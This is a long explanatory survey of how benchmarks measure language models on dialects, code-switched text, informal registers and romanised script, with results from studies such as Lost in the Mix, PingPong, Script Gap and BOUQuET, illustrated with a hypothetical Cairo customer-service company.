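Nearly all of these tests measure understanding. The model reads dialect and responds with a letter, a number, a program or an English translation. GPT-5.5's 88% on AAVE problems therefore doesn't measure whether it could write a natural sentence in AAVE.

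Writing a dialect appears to be harder than reading it. Kantharuban and colleagues found larger gaps when systems translated into a dialect than when they translated from it. They suggest that a model can handle some variation in its input but has no signal that it should produce the less common variety. Some of the extra gap may come from the scoring, because BLEU penalises correct dialect spellings in the output, a problem that doesn't arise when the output is in English. However, the Korean study used a classifier instead of BLEU to check the variety, and most of the models still failed to write the requested dialect.

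A test of understanding can't detect this kind of failure, or a drift towards the standard variety caused by an update. *DiaLLM* (2026) reports that benchmark scores don't reflect changes in the variety a model writes. Conversely, a fluent reply can hide a misunderstanding, which is why Mizumoto and colleagues chose translation for their test. If someone says in dialect that they ate a certain food today, a model that can't interpret the word for the food can still reply, "Was it good?"

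The Cairo company may not need a model that writes Egyptian Arabic. Its customers might be content with replies in simple standard Arabic, as long as the model understands what they want. The company could test understanding with matched pairs based on its customers' messages, and separately ask Egyptian speakers whether they like the replies.

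## Code-switching: why scores in two languages do not give the score for their mixture

Many of the Cairo company's customers use English words in their Egyptian Arabic. If a score sheet lists Arabic and English separately, the company has to guess how well a model handles the two together.

People switch languages at three levels. A customer who writes *ana mestanni men embare7. Where is my order?* ("I've been waiting since yesterday. Where is my order?") switches between sentences. The cancellation message quoted earlier switches within a sentence:

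| *3ayez* | *a3mel* | *cancel* | *lel* | *order* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | I-do | cancel | to-the | order |
| Arabic | Arabic | English | Arabic | English |

Arabic supplies the grammar here. The customer treats "cancel" as the name of an action and puts the Arabic verb for "do" in front of it. Linguists call the language that supplies the grammar the matrix language and the other the embedded language. Speakers can also switch languages inside a word, as in *orderat* ("orders"), which has an English stem and an Arabic plural ending.

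Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Learners Code-Switch*, counted these types in recordings of 39 Korean university students who practised spoken English with an AI partner and hadn't been asked to mix languages. Of their switches, 96.2% were within a sentence, 2.5% between sentences and 1.3% inside a word. Most put a short Korean noun phrase into an English sentence. The most common purpose, in 44% of cases, was to refer to something from Korean culture, such as a dish or a holiday. Students openly signalled that they couldn't find the English word in only 3% of cases, though some of the unexplained switches may have had the same cause. Customers writing to a shop would probably switch in different proportions and for different reasons.

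### Why a corpus with one language per file excludes mixing

FLORES keeps each language in a separate file, and the cancellation message belongs in neither the Egyptian file nor the English one. In the Egyptian file, its two English words would count as translation errors. A third file could hold the mixture, but 200 languages make 19,900 possible pairs, and speakers can mix each pair in many ways. The usual method of translating English sentences also wouldn't produce mixed text, because translators have no reason to leave part of a sentence in English.

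### The Code-Mixing Index

Researchers often measure how mixed a text is with the Code-Mixing Index. It goes back to Das and Gambäck (2014), in *Identifying Languages at the Word Level in Code-Mixed Indian Social Media Text*, and Gambäck and Das (2016), in *Comparing the Level of Code-Switching in Corpora*, developed it further. Jamatia, Gambäck and Das (2018), in *Collecting and Annotating Indian Social Media Code-Mixed Corpora*, use this version for a single sentence:

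C = 100 × (*N* − *m* + *P*) / 2*N*

*N* is the number of words in the sentence that belong to some language, so punctuation doesn't count. *m* is the number of those words in the most frequent language, and *P* is the number of times the language changes. A sentence in one language scores 0. The cancellation message has five words, three of them Arabic, and the language changes three times, so its index is 100 × (5 − 3 + 3) / 10 = 50.

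Figures from different papers may not be comparable because the papers may use different versions of the formula. The simplest version leaves out the switch points and gives this message 40. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) divides by *N* instead of 2*N* and doesn't multiply by 100, which gives the message 1.0. On that scale, a five-word sentence that changes language at every word gets 1.2.

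The index depends on how annotators label each word. Egyptians use "order" so routinely that an annotator could reasonably label it an Arabic word borrowed from English. The message would then have four Arabic words and two switch points, and its index would fall from 50 to 30.

It also does not depend on grammar or meaning. *Lel a3mel order 3ayez cancel* is nonsense, but it has the same words and the same number of switches as the real message, so it scores 50 too. A sentence with three English words and two Arabic ones in the same pattern would also score 50, although a model that is stronger in English might do much better on it.

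The sentence-level formula doesn't count switches between sentences. Jamatia and colleagues found that 79% of their Hindi–English messages were multilingual, but only 32% of the sentences and other utterances within them were. Their formula for a whole corpus adds a term for switches between utterances, but their printed totals match the formula only if that term is left out. In one Hindi–English collection, 24% of utterances contain a switch and 54% come directly after one, but the printed total of 31.3 does not include the 54%.

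### Identifying the language and splitting the text

Some systems first run a language identifier, a small program that labels each message so that the system can send it to the right translation model or support team. Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025), in *DIVERS-Bench*, tested eight identifiers on several kinds of text. They also tested whether the identifiers could name both languages in naturally written mixed sentences from ten language pairs. Five of the identifiers scored as follows:

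| Identifier | FLORES-200 | Tweets | Both languages found, best of ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 95.7 | 71.8 | 11.9% |
| ConLID | 95.5 | 60.5 | 0.4% |
| OpenLID | 92.7 | 67.2 | 16.0% |
| Langdetect | 99.7 | 75.7 | 5.1% |
| Franc | 82.9 | 30.5 | 1.2% |

The first two columns give F1, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. They cover only the languages each identifier supports. All eight identifiers did worse on tweets than on FLORES, by 14 to 52 points. Informal writing may explain only part of this drop, because the tweets are mostly in languages of the Iberian Peninsula, and a short message in Galician can look a lot like Portuguese or Spanish.

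Ojo and colleagues also cite large drops on the SMOL dataset as evidence that identifiers fail on informal text. But SMOL consists of professional translations into less widely used languages, so those drops probably reflect the languages more than the style.

The mixed-text results are much worse. The best was OpenLID's 16% on Basque–Spanish sentences, and most scores were close to zero. On 1,812 sentences in Egyptian Arabic and English, all five identifiers scored exactly zero. Labeling may partly explain this, if "Arabic" was counted as wrong when the expected label was "Egyptian Arabic". A more general reason for low scores on mixed text is that most identifiers divide a fixed total of probability among all languages, so the more they assign to one language, the less remains for the other.

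A chatbot that passes every message straight to a language model skips language identification, but the company would have a problem if it sorted messages by language first. Developers who use language identifiers to select web pages for training may also discard mixed text that a model could have learned from.

The language model's tokeniser might split *orderat* into "order" and its Arabic ending, or cut it somewhere less helpful. In chats from *PINGPONG* (Farhansyah, Zhafran and colleagues, 2026), a mixture of Hausa and English took about 1.5 tokens per word, and a mixture of Algerian Arabic, Standard Arabic and French took about 2.4. There are no matching chats in one language, so it's unclear how much mixing affects these counts. As with dialect, extra tokens make a model more expensive to use but don't necessarily cause mistakes.

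### How researchers make mixed text

To find out whether mixing languages itself causes errors, researchers need the same question in one language and in a mixture of two. People rarely write both versions, so researchers usually create the mixed one artificially.

The simplest method for generating code-switched text is word substitution. A program matches the words of a sentence, such as "I want to cancel the order", to those of its translation, *3ayez alghi el talab*, and swaps some of them. This can produce a plausible sentence like "I want to cancel the *talab*" or an implausible one like "I *3ayez* to cancel *el* order".

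Grammatical rules can exclude some of the bad sentences. The equivalence constraint allows a switch only where the two languages have the same word order. English puts the adjective before the noun ("the new order") and Arabic puts it after (*el talab el gedid*), so the rule forbids "the new *talab*". Another theory, the matrix language frame, requires one language to supply the grammar while the other contributes mainly content words.

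Researchers now usually prompt a language model to write mixed text, with or without such rules. *CodeMixBench* used GPT-4 Turbo to swap words where the grammar of both languages allowed it, and Winata and colleagues used GPT-5.2 with four sets of instructions.

Real speakers don't always follow the equivalence constraint. One of the Korean students said "I want to", then the Korean verb for "save", then "some money". The constraint rules this out because a Korean verb comes after its object. A program that swaps only nouns wouldn't produce this sentence either, and it would also miss the Egyptian pattern *a3mel cancel*.

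Automatic filters can make the text even less typical. CodeMixBench discards sentences that score below 0.1 on measures of how balanced the mixture is and how often it switches. A 25-word sentence with one foreign word in the middle scores about 0.08 on both, so the filter would discard it, even though many people mix languages this way.

### The same questions in one language and in two

Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Mix*, have the most useful comparison because they tested the mixed questions alongside versions in each of the two languages. They gave eight open models questions from Belebele, MMLU and XNLI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced nouns in the English text with Arabic, French, German or Chinese ones, and then put English nouns into text in those languages. These are some of the average scores:

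| Model and language | All in that language | That language with English nouns | English with that language's nouns | All in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Arabic | 35% | 48% | 47% | 57% |
| Llama 70B, Arabic | 61% | 66% | 66% | 70% |
| Qwen 72B, Arabic | 63% | 66% | 65% | 69% |
| Llama 70B, French | 68% | 68% | 67% | 70% |
| Qwen 72B, French | 68% | 68% | 65% | 69% |

With Arabic, these models' scores on mixed text are roughly halfway between their scores in the two languages. Adding English nouns to the Arabic text raised Mistral's score by 13 points, presumably because the nouns revealed what the questions were about. With French, averaging the scores in the two languages would not have predicted the scores on mixed text. Qwen scored 68% in French and 69% in English, but 65% in English with French nouns, so that mixture was harder for it than either language alone. Its score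 didn't change when the French text contained English nouns.

Part of Qwen's loss may come from how the test was built. Mohamed and colleagues mixed languages only in the questions of the MMLU items, so a French noun in a question might no longer match the English noun in an answer option. The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Qwen's scores rose to between 70% and 72%, above its English score without a note, when the prompt included a note that the text was mixed. The same kind of note lowered Llama 70B's score on English with Chinese nouns from 67% to 50%.

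Replacing about 20% of the words at random usually did no more harm than replacing nouns according to the grammatical rules. This doesn't show that grammar doesn't matter to model performance, because the two methods replace different words. Nouns carry much of a question's content, so replacing one may do more harm than replacing a word like "the".

CodeMixBench covers more languages but has a weaker comparison. It has eight tasks in 18 languages and combines 22 artificial datasets with 30 existing ones. The models date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o had these scores on the MMLU questions:

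| Text | GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| English only | 85.6% |
| Spanish–English | 86.3% |
| French–English | 85.3% |
| Chinese–English | 83.0% |
| Arabic–English | 80.4% |
| Nepali–English | 76.7% |
| Tamil–English | 70.8% |

The English score comes from a separate random sample of 1,000 questions, so the English and mixed-language questions aren't matched pairs. The Spanish–English score is higher than the English one by less than the chance variation in samples of this size, so it doesn't show that mixing in Spanish helps. The 15-point deficit for Tamil–English is too large to be chance, but without a score for the questions entirely in Tamil, we can't tell whether the English words helped. They did if GPT-4o would have scored, for example, 60% on the all-Tamil questions.

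Mixing languages lowered scores only slightly on maths problems. GPT-4 Turbo solved 95.2% of the English sample and between 92.1% and 94.1% of the mixed problems in four language pairs. Numbers look the same in many languages, which may help, but the problems were also easy for this model, so its score was less likely to fall.

Winata and colleagues used harder questions, taking short factual ones from SimpleQA Verified and mixing English with 12 other languages. Four of these languages appear both in their own script and in Latin letters, for 16 versions in all. Across 11 models, mixing lowered scores by an average of about 11% in relative terms. GPT-4.1, the strongest model, fell from 40.1 to 36.8 points, a loss of 8%. GPT-OSS 20B lost about a quarter of its score, while Qwen3 4B, which had only 8.4 points to begin with, lost almost nothing.

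The questions cover obscure facts, so a model may score low because it never learned the answers. The test again has no version entirely in the other language, so we can't tell whether GPT-4.1 did worst on Toba Batak–English, at 33.6, because of the mixing or because it is weak in Toba Batak.

Native speakers also rated how natural a sample of the questions sounded, on a five-point scale:

| Instructions for mixing | Naturalness | Average model score |
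|---|---|---|
| Switch at random | 3.53 | 14.5 |
| Switch naturally | 3.68 | 14.6 |
| Keep English grammar | 2.99 | 14.9 |
| Keep the other language's grammar | 3.88 | 14.4 |

Models scored highest on the least natural text and lowest on the most natural. The difference is only half a point, and four of the 11 models didn't follow the pattern. Still, the result suggests that a developer who tests on text with English grammar will, if anything, slightly underestimate the difficulty of what people write.

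Winata and colleagues also conclude that models do better on more heavily mixed text. Their Japanese–English questions have a mixing index of 0.63 with English grammar and 0.20 with Japanese grammar. But the questions with English grammar probably also contain more English, and the index can't separate the effect of more English from that of more mixing. The results of Mohamed and colleagues make the extra English the more likely explanation.

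None of these experiments measured safety, but good behaviour in each language separately may not hold for messages that mix them.

### Artificial text and real conversation

PingPong uses conversations in which groups of two to four people chatted on Discord for 15 minutes about an assigned topic. It has 100 conversations for each of five language combinations, such as Hausa–English and Sundanese–Indonesian–English. Models answer multiple-choice questions about each conversation, summarise it and identify its topic. The chats are more natural than generated text, but they are not quite ordinary messages, because the participants were recruited and encouraged to mix languages.

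The models tested were fairly small, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.6% on the answerable questions about Indonesian–English chats. Random guessing among the five options would give 20%, so difficulty alone can't explain the low score. One option was "No correct answer", and a model that chose it too often would get answerable questions wrong. The same model scored 88.7% on the Sundanese–Indonesian–English chats, although these mixed languages much more, with a mixing index of 0.76 compared with 0.47 for the Indonesian–English chats.

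Farhansyah and colleagues warn against comparing the languages because the questions differ from one language combination to another and many require local knowledge. Their results show that the tasks can be hard for small models, but there are no single-language versions to help measure how much of the difficulty comes from mixing.

PingPong shows more of what artificial conversations lack. It compares human conversations with dialogues GPT-4o wrote on the same topics. With two speakers, the human and generated dialogues had almost the same Code-Mixing Index, 0.53 and 0.54. But people used Discord's reply function to answer a particular message about 658 times per 50 conversations, while the generated dialogues had about three such replies. People also varied the length of their messages more, and some dominated the conversation. A model reading a real chat has to work out which earlier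 message a reply like "no, the other one" refers to, which is a separate skill from understanding two languages.

Human raters preferred the real chats overall, by 2.73 to 2.18 on a three-point scale, though agreement among the raters was slight. The preference was large for the Algerian chats (2.94 to 1.21) and almost absent for the Indonesian–English ones (2.72 to 2.69).

How often people mix languages also depends on who they are talking to. In the Korean recordings, 12.0% of the students' utterances contained a switch when the AI partner presented itself as understanding Korean, and 3.4% when it presented itself as understanding only English. A benchmark in which every item is mixed therefore can't predict the average loss across a company's messages. A company whose chatbot handles mixing well might also start to receive more mixed messages. Park, Han and colleagues found that language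 models playing learners switched very differently from the real students.

Some conclusions from artificial text probably apply to real messages. For example, English words are likely to help a model that is weak in the other language, whether researchers inserted them or a person wrote them. The size of a gain or loss is much less likely to carry over, because it depends on which words the researchers replaced and even on the prompt. Results from natural chats don't transfer easily to artificial text either, since a low score may come from a confusing conversation or the model's lack of local knowledge.

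None of these studies scored a model on natural and artificial mixtures of the same content. A fairer test would start with real mixed messages and have bilingual speakers rewrite each one in a single language.

### The language of the reply

A model that understands a mixed-language message still has to choose a language for its answer, and users rarely specify one. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) found that users specified the reply language in only 45 of 335 real Korean–English conversations with chatbots.

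The study then tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. For the simpler prompts, GPT-4o had inserted Korean phrases into English questions or English phrases into Korean ones. Native speakers judged which language they would expect in reply, and it was normally the one that supplied the grammar. The models replied in the expected language 61% to 86% of the time. In the harder prompts, the instruction was in one language and the text to work on was in the other. Someone who asks in Korean for edits to an English draft wants English back, but someone who asks in Korean what an English passage means wants an answer in Korean. On these prompts, the models replied in the expected language 58% to 68% of the time.

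When the prompt named the reply language, all five models almost always replied in it. When it didn't, they often failed to infer which language the user wanted. Most of the mistakes were replies in the other language when the user expected English. GPT-5.1 replied in English to only 8.8% of English questions that contained Chinese phrases. For English questions with Korean phrases, the models also tended to reply in the language of the last word, whatever its role in the sentence.

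The rates come from artificial prompts and may differ for real ones. The problem is fairly easy to reduce. Oh and colleagues considerably improved the choice of reply language by training on about 1,000 examples. A company whose customers all want Arabic can instruct its chatbot to reply in Arabic. This works less well if some customers write English sentences with a few Arabic words and expect replies in English.

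### Writing mixed text

A chatbot could also mix languages in its own replies. *CSWBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability by having twelve models write stories in Chinese with some English. The stories were about 700 characters long for 407 prompts and about 4,000 for another 400. Two language models judged whether each switch was plausible for the fictional character, suited the moment and added anything. They also rated the story as a whole, for a maximum total score of 20.

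GPT-5.5 had the highest average on the short stories (15.5), and GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest on the long ones (17.8). MiniMax-M2.5 was last on both (13.6 and 13.5). Models can evidently produce believable switches more easily than useful ones. In the short stories, nearly all switches were plausible for the character, averaging 4.98 out of 5, but they averaged only 3.26 for suiting the moment and 3.23 for adding something.

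Small differences between the top models mean little. GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the models tested, also helped write the prompts, marked the switches and served as one of the judges. Compared with human raters, it favoured GPT models by about half a point on the short stories, although the ranking stayed the same without its scores for those models. About 82% of the prompts came from an artificial corpus, so the test doesn't show how well models would mix languages with real people.

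Jiang and colleagues also compared 72 of the switches with all-Chinese versions. For switches that had scored high for adding something, the judges preferred the mixed version 57% of the time. For low-scoring switches, they preferred it 30% of the time and saw no difference in almost half of the comparisons. Chinese could therefore replace many of the switches without loss, even in stories designed to include them. CodeMixBench cites an earlier finding that multilingual users prefer chatbots that handle mixing well, but a customer-service bot can often do that by understanding a mixed message and replying in one language.

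## Informal registers and specialist language

Even a customer who writes only in Arabic, without mixing in English, may write nothing like the Arabic in a benchmark. Much of the difference is in register, which a list of the test's domains doesn't show. *BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with television news. An anchor reads a script, a trained spokesperson gives rehearsed answers that sound spontaneous, and a passer-by speaks without preparation. All three belong to the same domain, but their sentences differ in both grammar and vocabulary. A test built from news articles mostly contains writing that resembles the anchor's script.

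### What changes in informal writing

Informal features can cause trouble when the model reads a message, when a metric scores the model's output, or both.

| Feature | When the model reads it | When a metric scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Short turns ("and the other one?") | The meaning depends on earlier messages | One changed word is a large share of the text |
| Dropped words ("still not here") | The model has to work out what is missing | A translation that fills in the missing words may not match the reference |
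| Slang | The word may be too new or too local to appear much in training data | The other language may have several equivalents, or none |
| Emoji | An emoji can reverse the meaning, as in sarcastic praise | Translators have no agreed way of rendering one |
| Unsettled spelling | The tokeniser may split a rare spelling into unfamiliar pieces | A correct spelling can count as a mismatch |
| Romanised text | The model may have seen little of the language in Latin letters | Output in the wrong script matches almost nothing in the reference |

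The right-hand column applies only when the model writes text. If the task is to send a message to the right department, the model outputs only a label, so every point it loses comes from a mistake in reading. In translation both columns can apply, and a low score doesn't show which one explains it.

*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna et al., 2026), a report on Meta's translation models for more than 1,600 languages, gives an example of informal language. In a Swedish dialogue, someone who has left a purse at work ends by saying, in effect, "Oh! Sorry, but please take it with you." A system that saw only this line translated it as "Oh! Excuse me, but take it kindly." The missing context was a bigger problem than the informal Swedish. The researchers remark that even a person could misread the line without knowing about the purse.

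In a scoring example, the Swedish translation of an English sentence beginning "Sorry man, I am going to Shirdi" left out "man" and put nothing equally familiar in its place. Human raters gave the translation a very low score for losing the informal address. Automatic metrics scored it much higher because nearly everything else was right.

Some of the tools that researchers use to describe their data also fail on romanised text. Gawande and Singh (2026), in *IndicTalk*, used language models to generate about 1.3 million chats that mix English with one of nine Indian languages, in both native and Latin script. They kept a native-script chat only if every turn reached a minimum Code-Mixing Index. They dropped this rule for the romanised chats because software can't reliably identify a word's language when both languages are in Latin letters. They also left out an automatic fluency score for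 these chats because the spelling varies too much.

The native-script chats averaged 0.87 on a measure of how evenly the two languages are balanced, and the romanised ones averaged 0.51. Gawande and Singh attribute the difference to unreliable language labels, but some of it could be real, since only the native-script chats had to pass the minimum.

### Romanised text against native script

Sorting tasks measure the effect of romanised input most cleanly, because the scoring is the same in either script. *Script Gap* (2025) tested how well language models sort health messages from real users, written in six Indian languages, by the attention they need. According to a summary in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), F1 was 5 to 12 points lower on romanised messages than on native-script ones.

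People who type in Latin letters may also describe their symptoms differently, which could itself cause a gap on real messages. *Script Gap* therefore repeated the comparison on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, with identical content in both scripts. The average drop across five models was 5.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 3 points on both the real messages and the matched ones.

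*Script Gap* concludes that the script itself causes the gap. The matched messages support this, but the script probably doesn't explain all of the loss on real messages. In Hindi and Punjabi, the gap was smaller on HealthBench than on the real messages, so something else about the real messages, such as typing errors, may have widened it.

The losses also varied widely around the averages, by language and by model, and a company couldn't have predicted them from a native-script score. On the real messages, the loss for Nepali often exceeded 15 points and reached 24. Some models lost 20 to 30 points in Kannada and Telugu. In Punjabi, Claude and Llama 4 lost little, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 lost considerably more.

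The gap has two likely explanations. Romanisation may lose information, because two different native spellings can look the same in Latin letters. Or models may have been trained on too little romanised text.

*5-Dialects-BN* (2026), a study of Bengali dialects, claims to prove that romanisation destroys information. Models did worse when the text was romanised by machine, under all three schemes tested, and converting it back to Bengali script by rule recovered almost none of the lost performance. But the converted text still had 14% to 21% of its characters wrong, and at most 14% of the items matched the original exactly. A model would be expected to struggle with Bengali this badly misspelled, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lost information from the effect of the misspellings.

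*One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) is better evidence on this point, and it favours the second explanation. It compared small models trained from scratch on romanised text with models trained on native script. The romanised models did only 1.3% worse on average with one conversion tool and 0.5% worse with another. Even Vietnamese showed no notable drop, although the first tool removes tone marks. Latin letters evidently preserve most of the information these tasks need.

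Those models were trained and tested on text that a program had romanised in one consistent way. A customer in Cairo may spell the same word *delwa2ty* in one message and *dlw2ty* in the next, so training on romanised text might help less with real messages than these results suggest.

Token counts don't explain the losses. In *5-Dialects-BN*, Llama 3.1 8B needed only about a third as many tokens for romanised Bengali as for Bengali script, yet models performed worse on the romanised text. The amount of romanised text in training probably also differs by language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) had Llama 3 8B translate romanised text into English and used BERTScore to measure similarity to a human reference. The translations scored 0.67 for Russian and 0.42 for Hindi. The paper presents both scores as evidence that the model had learned what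 romanised words mean, but the Hindi score is a weak basis for offering a service in romanised Hindi.

For the Cairo company, testing the model on messages exactly as customers type them would be cheaper and more informative than converting them to Arabic script first. The Bengali result shows that a rule-based converter can introduce as many problems as it removes.

### A reversed ranking in Jinghpaw

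Romanisation lowers a model's score, but a company choosing between two models mostly needs to know which is better. *Languages Still Left Behind* reports an experiment in which the model that did better on formal text did worse on dialogue.

The researchers started with two versions of Meta's NLLB translation model, with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each further on Jinghpaw–English sentence pairs from three sources: 38,113 from recorded narratives such as folktales, 3,151 example sentences from a dictionary, and 121,081 from the web. The web pairs were what remained of about a million after filtering. They then tested the models on other narratives, on FLORES+ and on 222 sentences of dialogue from a published Jinghpaw reader. These are the results for translation into English, with BLEU first and chrF++ second:

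| System | Narratives | FLORES+ | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB 600M, original | 2.32 / 20.34 | 12.77 / 35.47 | 17.35 / 32.42 |
| NLLB 600M, further trained | 12.86 / 31.91 | 6.88 / 30.03 | 23.35 / 41.67 |
| NLLB 1.3B, original | 2.29 / 19.72 | 13.95 / 37.27 | 16.66 / 33.44 |
| NLLB 1.3B, further trained | 13.40 / 32.19 | 4.87 / 27.25 | 22.44 / 39.81 |

The original 600M model beats the further-trained one by 5.9 BLEU points on FLORES+ but loses to it by 6.0 on dialogue. Someone choosing between them for a Jinghpaw chat service by their FLORES+ scores would have picked the worse model.

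The dialogue test has only 222 sentences, so a few lucky translations could noticeably change a score. The researchers further trained 16 systems, covering four combinations of training data, two model sizes and both directions of translation. But all 16 did worse than the original on FLORES+ and better on dialogue, on both metrics. Because all 16 were tested on the same dialogues, their agreement doesn't make up for the small sample, but it makes an accident of training unlikely.

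The size of the gain is less certain. Training on the dictionary alone raised the 1.3B model's dialogue score by 7.9 BLEU points and the 600M model's by 0.7. Training on the narratives alone helped the 600M model more, raising its score by 5.1 points and the 1.3B model's by 1.4.

The poor quality of the Jinghpaw text in FLORES+ is a more serious problem. When a model translates into English, that text is the input and the reference is the original English, which is sound, so a model that faithfully translates a garbled sentence scores poorly. This may explain some of the drop on FLORES+, but some may also reflect a real loss of ability, since a model trained heavily on folktales could lose some of its ability to translate news.

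The gain on dialogue is also confounded. The narratives, the dictionary and the dialogues all come from the work of one linguist, Keita Kurabe, who is also an author of the paper. The further-trained models may have learned Kurabe's spelling conventions and style of English translation as well as everyday Jinghpaw. Dialogues collected by someone else would be a fairer test.

The paper's summary is also partly wrong. It says the original models scored highest on FLORES+ and much lower on the narratives and dialogues. This is true of the narratives, but all the original models got a higher BLEU score on dialogue than on FLORES+. The order by chrF++ depends on the direction of translation. Neither comparison means much, because BLEU scores from different test sets aren't comparable. Short, simple sentences with predictable wording are easier to match than long sentences about topics such as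 tennis. Only comparisons between systems on the same test are informative, and those support the reversal.

*Retrieval-Enhanced Cultural Evaluation for Social Media Translation Training* (2026) describes a similar case in Chinese, with models trained to translate social media posts. On FLORES, their BLEU and chrF scores fell below those of the models they started from, while scores from LLM judges stayed above 93%. One output turned "assisted Carter in diplomatically handling world affairs" into "helped Carter handle a lot of international stuff". BLEU penalises this output because it shares few words with the reference, but it also leaves out the diplomacy, as the paper acknowledges. A company that wants friendly replies might accept that loss in a chat window but not in a contract.

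### BOUQuET, a test with registers built in

Andrews and colleagues, at Meta, built BOUQuET from new source text instead of adapting FLORES+. Linguists wrote 250 sentences in each of eight languages: Egyptian Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish. The sentences form short paragraphs in eight domains: instructions, conversations, fiction, social media posts, comments on those posts, other web pages, reflective pieces and a miscellaneous group. Because the text was new, no model could have been trained on it before its release.

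The Egyptian part is unusually realistic for a benchmark because its writers used Egyptian Arabic for informal text and Modern Standard Arabic for formal text, as Egyptians do.

Each sentence has a three-letter register label. The letters stand for three properties:

- Connectedness is the link between writer and reader. A contract is impersonal, a story has readers but doesn't address them, a talk addresses people who can't reply, and a text message addresses someone who can.
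- Preparedness is the time that went into the wording, from a spontaneous reaction to a text that someone has edited repeatedly.
- Social differential is the writer's standing relative to the reader. The writer may address a known equal, an assumed equal, someone lower or someone higher.

A customer's "where's my order??" would probably be labelled *mra* (multi-directional, reactive and addressed to an assumed equal). A careful letter to a consumer-protection office could be labelled *mcl* (multi-directional, composed and lower-to-higher). These labels let a tester compare a model's results on the two kinds of message, even when both are about a late parcel.

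Meta's *BOUQuET* has grown from 55 languages in the published paper to 275 language varieties on the current dataset card, including romanised Egyptian Arabic, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu, Tamil and Telugu. The public portion has 504 sentences for development and 854 for testing, and Meta keeps another 632 private.

The redesign removes less translationese than one might expect. The linguists each wrote 250 sentences in their own language and translated them into English, then translated the other 1,750 sentences from English into their own language. Seven-eighths of the Egyptian text is therefore translated from English, even though much of its content was not originally in English. In the languages added since, all of the text is translated.

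The informal text is also tidier than real messages. The writers had to avoid toxic language and keep emoji to a minimum, because there is no agreed way to translate emoji into hundreds of languages. They could include hesitations such as "um" only if these were translatable.

The instructions for volunteers who add languages to Meta's *BOUQuET* have a similar effect. If a sentence sounds equally natural with and without code-switching, volunteers must choose the version without it. They would choose *3ayez alghi el order* ("I want to cancel the order") over *3ayez a3mel cancel lel order* if both sounded equally natural. If they can't find an equivalent for texting shorthand such as "LOL", they write out its meaning, which makes the text more formal.

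Andrews and colleagues checked BOUQuET's coverage by comparing it with public collections of text such as Reddit posts, dialogues, fiction and news. They converted 2,000 sentences from each collection into numerical vectors and calculated how far each benchmark's vectors would have to move to match them. BOUQuET was the closest match in every domain, ahead of FLORES+, NLLB-MD and NTREX-128.

This favours BOUQuET somewhat, because its makers had studied the same collections to decide how long and complex their sentences should be. NTREX-128 consists entirely of news, so one would expect it to be closest to the news articles. The measure may reward general variety more than a match in domain. It also has no natural unit, so a smaller distance doesn't show how much better a score on BOUQuET would predict performance on real chat.

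On another measure, the datasets differ little. Andrews and colleagues calculated how evenly grammatical forms are spread across the English side of each dataset, and all the values fell between roughly 2.8 and 3.2, with conversations and fiction towards the top. BOUQuET clearly improves the kinds of text included, but there is less evidence that its sentences are grammatically very different.

### Whether BOUQuET changes the rankings

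Andrews and colleagues tested 14 translation systems on nine large languages. They used CometKiwi, the metric that needs no reference, on which higher is better. Four of the systems scored as follows:

| System | BOUQuET | FLORES+ | NTREX-128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| NLLB 3.3B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

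The reported system rankings change between test sets, with three changes of position between BOUQuET and FLORES+ and four between FLORES+ and NTREX-128. The last two are both formal, so the three changes are not evidence that informal text reorders the systems. Many of the scores are within 0.01 of one another, so a tiny difference can move a system several places. The correlation is 0.95 between BOUQuET and FLORES+ and 0.99 between the two formal tests, which hints that BOUQuET differs slightly more from FLORES+ than NTREX-128 does.

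NLLB came second on FLORES+ in the figures Andrews and colleagues report, although they write that Llama and Aya Expanse took the top two places on every test. Most systems scored a little higher on BOUQuET than on the other tests, which the researchers take to mean that it is easier to translate. Clearly written, consistently spelled informal text needn't be harder for a model than an encyclopaedia entry.

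Alastruey and colleagues tested more systems in many more languages. Two of Meta's new models took the top two places on both tests. OMT-LLaMA 8B had a negligible lead over OMT-NLLB on BOUQuET, with 36.7 chrF++ points to 36.6, but trailed it by 49.4 to 50.9 on FLORES+. The two tests also cover different languages. Developers have practically no parallel text for 53 of the languages in BOUQuET, compared with three in FLORES+. The change in order could easily come from the languages rather than the registers.

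Another experiment in the same report avoids this problem by using the same five African languages for both tests. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and NLLB on six combinations of new data, including a set with dialogue, casual writing and stories. They then compared each trained model with the original in both directions of translation, which gives 24 comparisons. Scores on both BOUQuET and FLORES+ rose in 22 of them. In the clearest exception, NLLB lost 1.2 points on BOUQuET and gained 0.8 on FLORES+ when translating from English. Reversals like the Jinghpaw one seem to be uncommon when the training data is varied.

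Alastruey and colleagues had people rate translations on a five-point scale that accounts for register and the surrounding paragraph. OMT-LLaMA systems beat the strongest competitor in 44 of 57 translation directions, averaging 3.38 against 2.67. The researchers describe this as a jump from "useless" to "useful" in many directions, but still well short of good.

These ratings also show that the automatic rankings are only partly reliable. Averaged over translation directions, sentence-level BLEU had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the human scores, and chrF++ had 0.41. Meta's new metric, BLASER 3, reached 0.52 when combined with a check that the output was in the right language. English to Egyptian Arabic was among the directions with the lowest agreement. Raters often marked translations down for being in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, and none of the metrics detected this.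 The Cairo company could find BOUQuET's Egyptian sentences very useful, but it would need Egyptian readers to score a model's output.

### Social media posts and transcribed speech

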